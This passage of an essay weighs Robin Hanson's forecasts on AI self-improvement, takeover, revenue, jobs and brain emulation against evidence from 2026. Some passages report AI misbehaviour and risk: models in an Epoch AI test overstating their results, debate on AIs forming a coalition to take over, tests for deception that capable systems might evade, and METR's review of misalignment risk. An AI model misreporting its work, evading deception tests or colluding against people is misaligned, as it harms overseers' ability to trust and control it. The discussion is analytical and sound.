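He also said the systems did almost nothing to improve themselves. This has changed too. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. But Hanson set a stricter condition in 2023, when he said that a system would need to be very good at designing and testing new AI architectures even to attempt foom. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, tested a related skill in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

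So AI speeds up AI research but cannot yet run it alone. For now, improving AI depends on a company's staff, chips and experiments, which is closer to Hanson's self-improving corporation than to a machine that rewrites itself in a week. The test covers only one kind of research, however, and newer models may soon do much better.

His last observation, that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, has held up well. The strongest public models come from three rivals, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. Public comparisons leave out unreleased models, but the field does not appear to be led by the lone project that foom requires.

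Individual models sometimes jump ahead of the trend. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. This fits the pattern Hanson described, in which narrower fields see larger jumps. A seven-month lead in one skill is tiny compared with what foom would involve, but Anthropic thought the model dangerous enough to restrict it to selected organisations.

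### Danger without foom

Many people who expect smooth progress still fear an AI takeover. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, made this point in June 2022 in the forum discussion *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*. He expected AI systems to gain influence slowly at first, then quickly as they accelerated research, and finally to act together against people. He noted that European colonisers divided up much of the world even though they constantly fought one another.

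He also imagined an Atlantis whose people buy European goods and labour but are not allowed to learn how any of the technology works. By 1800 Europeans run its economy and outnumber the natives a hundred to one. The change was gradual and the Europeans began as servants, yet Kokotajlo thought the Atlanteans should have been afraid from the start.

Someone who appears to be Hanson replied that he could believe AIs would become powerful, but not that they would naturally form a coalition against humans. He said that people will build them and that each will start out working for someone. In Quillette, Hanson wrote that humans rarely start violent revolutions, mainly because they fear punishment and because whoever wins one may become the target of the next. He expected similar pressures to restrain AIs. But he accepted that a coalition of AIs and their allies might seize most property, and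 that most humans might then die.

Kokotajlo agreed that building the AIs gives people a huge advantage, but only if they use it to align the systems or limit their abilities. Competition between AIs protects people only if the AIs have different goals, and he thought rival factions might never form because many systems could be copies of one model or products of similar training.

His other safeguard was testing, including tests for deception in unusual situations. A critic in the forum discussion of the Quillette essay replied that methods that work on deceptive people would not stop a sufficiently capable deceptive system.

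In October 2026 METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. If abilities keep rising, even gradually, METR's main reason for reassurance will weaken.

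## Commercial value, jobs and brain emulations

Hanson judged AI largely by what people would pay for it. Near the end of the AI segment, he said the field had a history of impressive demonstrations that "never really translated much into commercial value". He had just said that society's use of computers had improved fairly steadily for 70 years. The two claims need separate tests because an AI company can make a lot of money before the overall economy changes noticeably.

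### The booms he had in mind

Hanson had been suspicious of demonstrations for years. In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* (Hanson, 2015), he reviewed Martin Ford's book about a jobless future under a subheading about people who see omens of catastrophe in new tech demos. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that, from the outside, the current AI boom looked no different from earlier ones.

Hanson said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that excitement about AI or automation returns about every thirty years. He listed the 1910s, 1930s, 1960s, 1980s and 2010s, plus a burst of worry in the 1820s that machines would take all the jobs. Each time, investors put in money, students changed fields and journalists predicted upheaval. During the 1980s boom, which drew him to Silicon Valley, companies were selling expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Only the last three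 booms on his list provide much evidence about AI products, since computers came into substantial use in the 1950s.

Hanson's rough estimate was that if people have forecast the same revolution five times and it has never come, the chance that it is coming now may be no more than one in five. He thought that could still be high enough to deserve attention. But days before ChatGPT came out, he misjudged the latest boom, saying it was near its tail end, or at least past its peak.

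### Revenue since ChatGPT

Hanson's claim about demonstrations fairly described the field when he made it. The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had hardly any revenue in 2022. The prediction market *Will OpenAI reach $12B annualized revenue by end of 2025?* gives figures for OpenAI's later revenue. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), Fortune reported Anthropic's revenue for two quarters, taken from a securities filing. The table multiplies each quarter's figure by four to give a yearly rate.

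| Date | Company | Revenue at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | OpenAI | $1 billion |
| February 2024 | OpenAI | $2 billion |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | $3.4 billion |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | $12 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Anthropic | $5.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | $68 billion |

Hanson seems to have bet against this. *Will Robin Hanson win a bet*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, concerned his wager that OpenAI's GPT language models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. The title gives no stakes or odds, so it is hard to say how confident he was. His position was reasonable at the time. In *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the blogger Scott Alexander discussed what appears to be the same question, found forecasters split, and thought $1 billion was a sensible 50-50 point.

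On those terms, Hanson lost by a wide margin. Even if OpenAI's revenue had not grown between the dates in the table, it would have taken in about $3.1 billion from August 2023 to the end of 2024, nearly all of it from GPT models. Metaculus forecasters ended up giving him a 0.1% chance of winning.

OpenAI had 3 million paying business users by June 2025, up from 2 million in February (Fortune, 2025). That November its chief executive said revenue was "well more" than the reported $13 billion a year and hinted at $100 billion by 2027, according to Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*. Anthropic, which earned most of its money from developers, especially for writing code, grew faster. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year before. At that rate, Anthropic alone would earn in a year 80% of what the two companies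 had together projected for 2027, a forecast that The Information had called optimistic.

Profit has been harder to achieve. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that from August to December 2025 OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent $4 billion on the computing needed to answer users. By that estimate, it roughly broke even after staff, marketing and office costs, excluding the computing used to develop its models. In the filing that Fortune described, Anthropic reported an operating profit for the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $567 million for the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its growth from one quarter to the next also slowed, from about 144% to about 47%.

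An operating loss of 3% of revenue is small for a company growing this fast, and customers are paying for something they find useful. Hanson's generalisation therefore no longer holds for language models. It is still uncertain whether the companies can keep prices above their costs while competing with one another and building larger systems.

### Has the economy changed pace?

Anthropic's $68 billion in sales is still less than half a percent of the more than $15 trillion that American employers pay their staff each year. Hanson prefers this kind of comparison. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he proposed watching for when income from computers and software matches income from human workers. He said the share from computers and software had risen over the past 50 to 70 years but was still small, and that on past trends the crossover was a long way off.

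A small share can grow quickly, though. If Anthropic's sales doubled every year, they would exceed the total US wage bill in about eight years. No company is likely to manage that, but forecasts of this kind depend heavily on the growth rate they assume.

Hanson had also looked for an automation revolution in older data. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2020) scored about 900 kinds of American jobs by how automated they were in each year from 1999 to 2019. They found that the job features that best predicted automation did not change over that period, and that jobs that became more automated did not predictably gain or lose pay or workers. This supports his picture of steady change up to 2019, but the data stop before the language models that might have ended that steadiness.

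Most of the figures for late 2026 still fit a gradual spread of AI. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour had risen 2.1% in a year, at the low end of annual growth rates over the previous two years. At that rate, productivity takes 33 years to double. It should be rising far faster if machines were suddenly doing much of the work.

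The layoffs that companies attribute to AI are also a small share of the total. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 of them between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a country where employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. The count is rough, since some firms may blame AI for cuts they wanted anyway and others may stop hiring rather than lay people off. Goldman did see AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of tech. It also estimated that construction jobs tied to data centres were 319,000 above trend, so the building boom may be offsetting some of the losses for now.

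Labour's share of income is the figure most likely to show a break. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. A falling share is what one would expect if machines were replacing workers, but the share has drifted down since about 1970. The rest of income includes rents, taxes and every kind of profit, so it is a poor measure of what computers earn.

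Hanson said in November 2022 that if a break were coming, investors would bid up the most suitable computers and the companies likely to own the new software. He thought AI had so far had little effect on the value of the computer industry as a whole, and that the dot-com boom of the late 1990s had moved technology prices more. Anthropic disclosed in its November 2026 securities filing about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Investors now clearly expect something large, as they also did in 1999.

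A bet agreed in August 2026 gives an idea of how big an unmistakable break would be. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if American output per head grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Otherwise, the economist Benjamin Moll and one partner win. The two sides measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession does not count. MacAskill's side put up $60,000 against $240,000, so their side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of such growth above 20%. The government's revised estimate for the third quarter of 2026 put growth in the whole economy at a yearly rate of 4.3%, as Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). AI investment contributed to this growth, which was fast for the United States but far below 15%.

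Hanson has kept to his steadiness claim, which has held up much better than his remark about demonstrations. The topics of his later interview on The Cognitive Revolution include the idea that automation grows steadily even though computing power grows exponentially, and that chess and routine benchmarks are poor guides to what AI will do in the economy. When a reader of his blog wrote that AI felt as if it were improving at least five times faster than the internet had in the 1990s, the reply, apparently Hanson's, was that the relevant measure would be using the systems to change big parts of the economy, not personal experience of them.

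### Insurance against losing every job at once

Hanson does take sudden mass unemployment seriously as a possibility, and has long recommended insuring against it. Most people own little besides their ability to earn wages, so they would be in trouble if machines took over most work quickly. His plan, which he set out on his blog, uses ordinary investments:

1. Define the event precisely. He suggested that labour force participation, the share of adults who have or want a job, falls from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years, by a set date.
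2. Take a broad fund of shares, bonds and property from around the world.
3. Split each share of the fund into two tickets. One becomes the full share if the event happens, and the other becomes the full share if it does not.
4. Sell the first kind of ticket to workers and the second to investors.

Suppose a share costs $100 and the workers' ticket sells for $5. If the event happens, the worker gets the share for $5; otherwise the investor gets it for $95. The ticket price would also serve as a public forecast of the event's probability, here roughly 5%, although the ticket would cost more than that probability implies if people expected the fund to rise sharply in value after automation.

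Hanson estimated that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year, but that would replace only one year's wage. A worker who expected to lose twenty years of pay would need about twenty times as much cover, unless the fund did extremely well. The tickets also pay out only under narrow conditions. If American labor force participation fell from a little above 60% to 20% over fifteen years, they would pay nothing, although tens of millions of people would have lost their work. The plan therefore protects workers less against the gradual change Hanson expects than against a sudden break, which he thinks unlikely.

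One critic objected that mass unemployment could damage society in ways that money would not repair. Hanson answered that the more people had insurance, the less damage there would be.

### How an em would work

Brain emulation is the route by which Hanson thought machines might replace workers abruptly. Nobody has to understand how thinking works to make an em. In outline, engineers would have to do three things:

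1. Scan a particular human brain in enough detail to record its cells, their types and their connections.
2. Build a computer model of each type of cell that turns incoming signals into outgoing ones as the real cell does.
3. Fill in the scanned map with these models, run the whole on a fast enough computer, and connect it to a real or simulated body.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hanson said that an emulation that was only 25% effective would be worth nothing. If the cell models were somewhat wrong, the errors would spread and the whole would no longer behave like a brain. He compared this to deleting one in every hundred gates from a computer chip. He accepted the objection that brains, unlike chips, have a lot of redundancy, but said this only meant there was a threshold below which the emulation would still be useless.

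The threshold could be sharp because errors in the cell models compound. Suppose an action depends on a chain of 100 cell responses, all of which must be right. If each model is right 99% of the time, the whole chain works 37% of the time. At 99.9% it works 90% of the time, and at 99.99% it works 99% of the time. Real brains have many parallel routes, so they would tolerate more error, but success would still rise sharply at some lower level of accuracy.

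In economic terms, then, ems would arrive in one large jump, unlike the many small steps Hanson expected from other AI. Their spread could still be gradual. If the first ems cost a billion dollars each and the interest rate is 5%, an em has to earn $50 million a year to cover the interest, and very few jobs are worth that. If the price then halved every two years, it would reach $1 million in about twenty years. An em would then cost $50,000 a year before running costs and could compete with many workers. Hanson saw one way for the disruption to be sudden. If the cell models are the last problem to be solved, computers may already be cheap by then, and the first ems would be cheap too.

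### What ems would do to the economy

Hanson's conversation on The Jim Rutt Show included the claim that once ems are cheap enough for some work, "they're cheap enough to do everything." In *The Age of Em*, he argues that owners could copy a good worker as often as they liked, so competition would push wages down to about the cost of running an em. Humans could no longer earn a living from work and would depend on what they owned, which is one more reason for the insurance.

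He estimated that the world economy, which now doubles about every 15 years, might double every month or faster. Monthly doubling would multiply output by about 4,000 in a year. Ems would also take over writing software and improving machine learning, so ordinary automation would continue on the same path, but much faster.

Hanson told Fridman that ems would spend most of their time in virtual reality and would think of it simply as reality, much as people now live among painted walls without thinking about the pipes behind them. An em could store copies of itself at different ages, talk to them later, or let a younger copy take its place. An em that copied itself would have to decide which copy kept its property and which had the right to stay with its lover.

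Hanson has a personal stake in brain emulation, because he has arranged for a cryonics company to freeze his head when doctors give up on him. He gave himself "at least a 5%" chance of living again, mainly by emulation, since that would not require anyone to revive his body. For this to work, the freezing has to preserve enough detail, the company has to survive, and someone in the future has to want to run his emulation. He must therefore think the chance that emulation will ever be possible is well above 5%. The figure doesn't imply a date, because his brain could stay frozen until the technology exists.

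### Where brain emulation stands

In May 2022 Hanson wrote in *Foom Update* that recent AI systems gave little indication of whether brain emulations or advanced AI would come first. The two technologies have since advanced at very different speeds.

Brain mapping has made real progress. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) maps the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, which covers about a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion connections. The researchers had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse was alive. Even so, a cubic millimetre is about a five-hundredth of a mouse's brain, and a human brain has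 roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

Researchers have started to use these maps in simulations. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a computer model of the entire fly brain. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and help to start feeding. It did so even though every neuron in the model follows the same simple rule, adding up its inputs and firing when the total is high enough.

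That result bears on Hanson's threshold. Scientists found a rough copy of a fly's brain useful, so a partial emulation can have some value. But the copy is nothing like a complete fly, and a human emulation of the same quality would do no work for an employer.

The model also skipped most of the recipe's second step. A wiring map shows which cells connect, but does not directly measure how strongly each one responds, how chemicals spreading through the brain alter its behaviour, or how connections change as the animal learns. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but decades of further work did not produce a simulation that does everything the worm does. For ems, modelling the cells may be harder than scanning them.

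No emulation of a mammal's whole brain exists, while companies already pay for language models that do part of their employees' work. As of 2026, advanced AI looks much more likely than ems to come first, unless AI speeds up brain research enough to close the gap. In November 2022, Hanson still left the order open, saying ems might arrive before ordinary software had taken over most paid work. He later compared ems with language models on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, but he is not known to have said that the AI boom changed his mind about which would come first.
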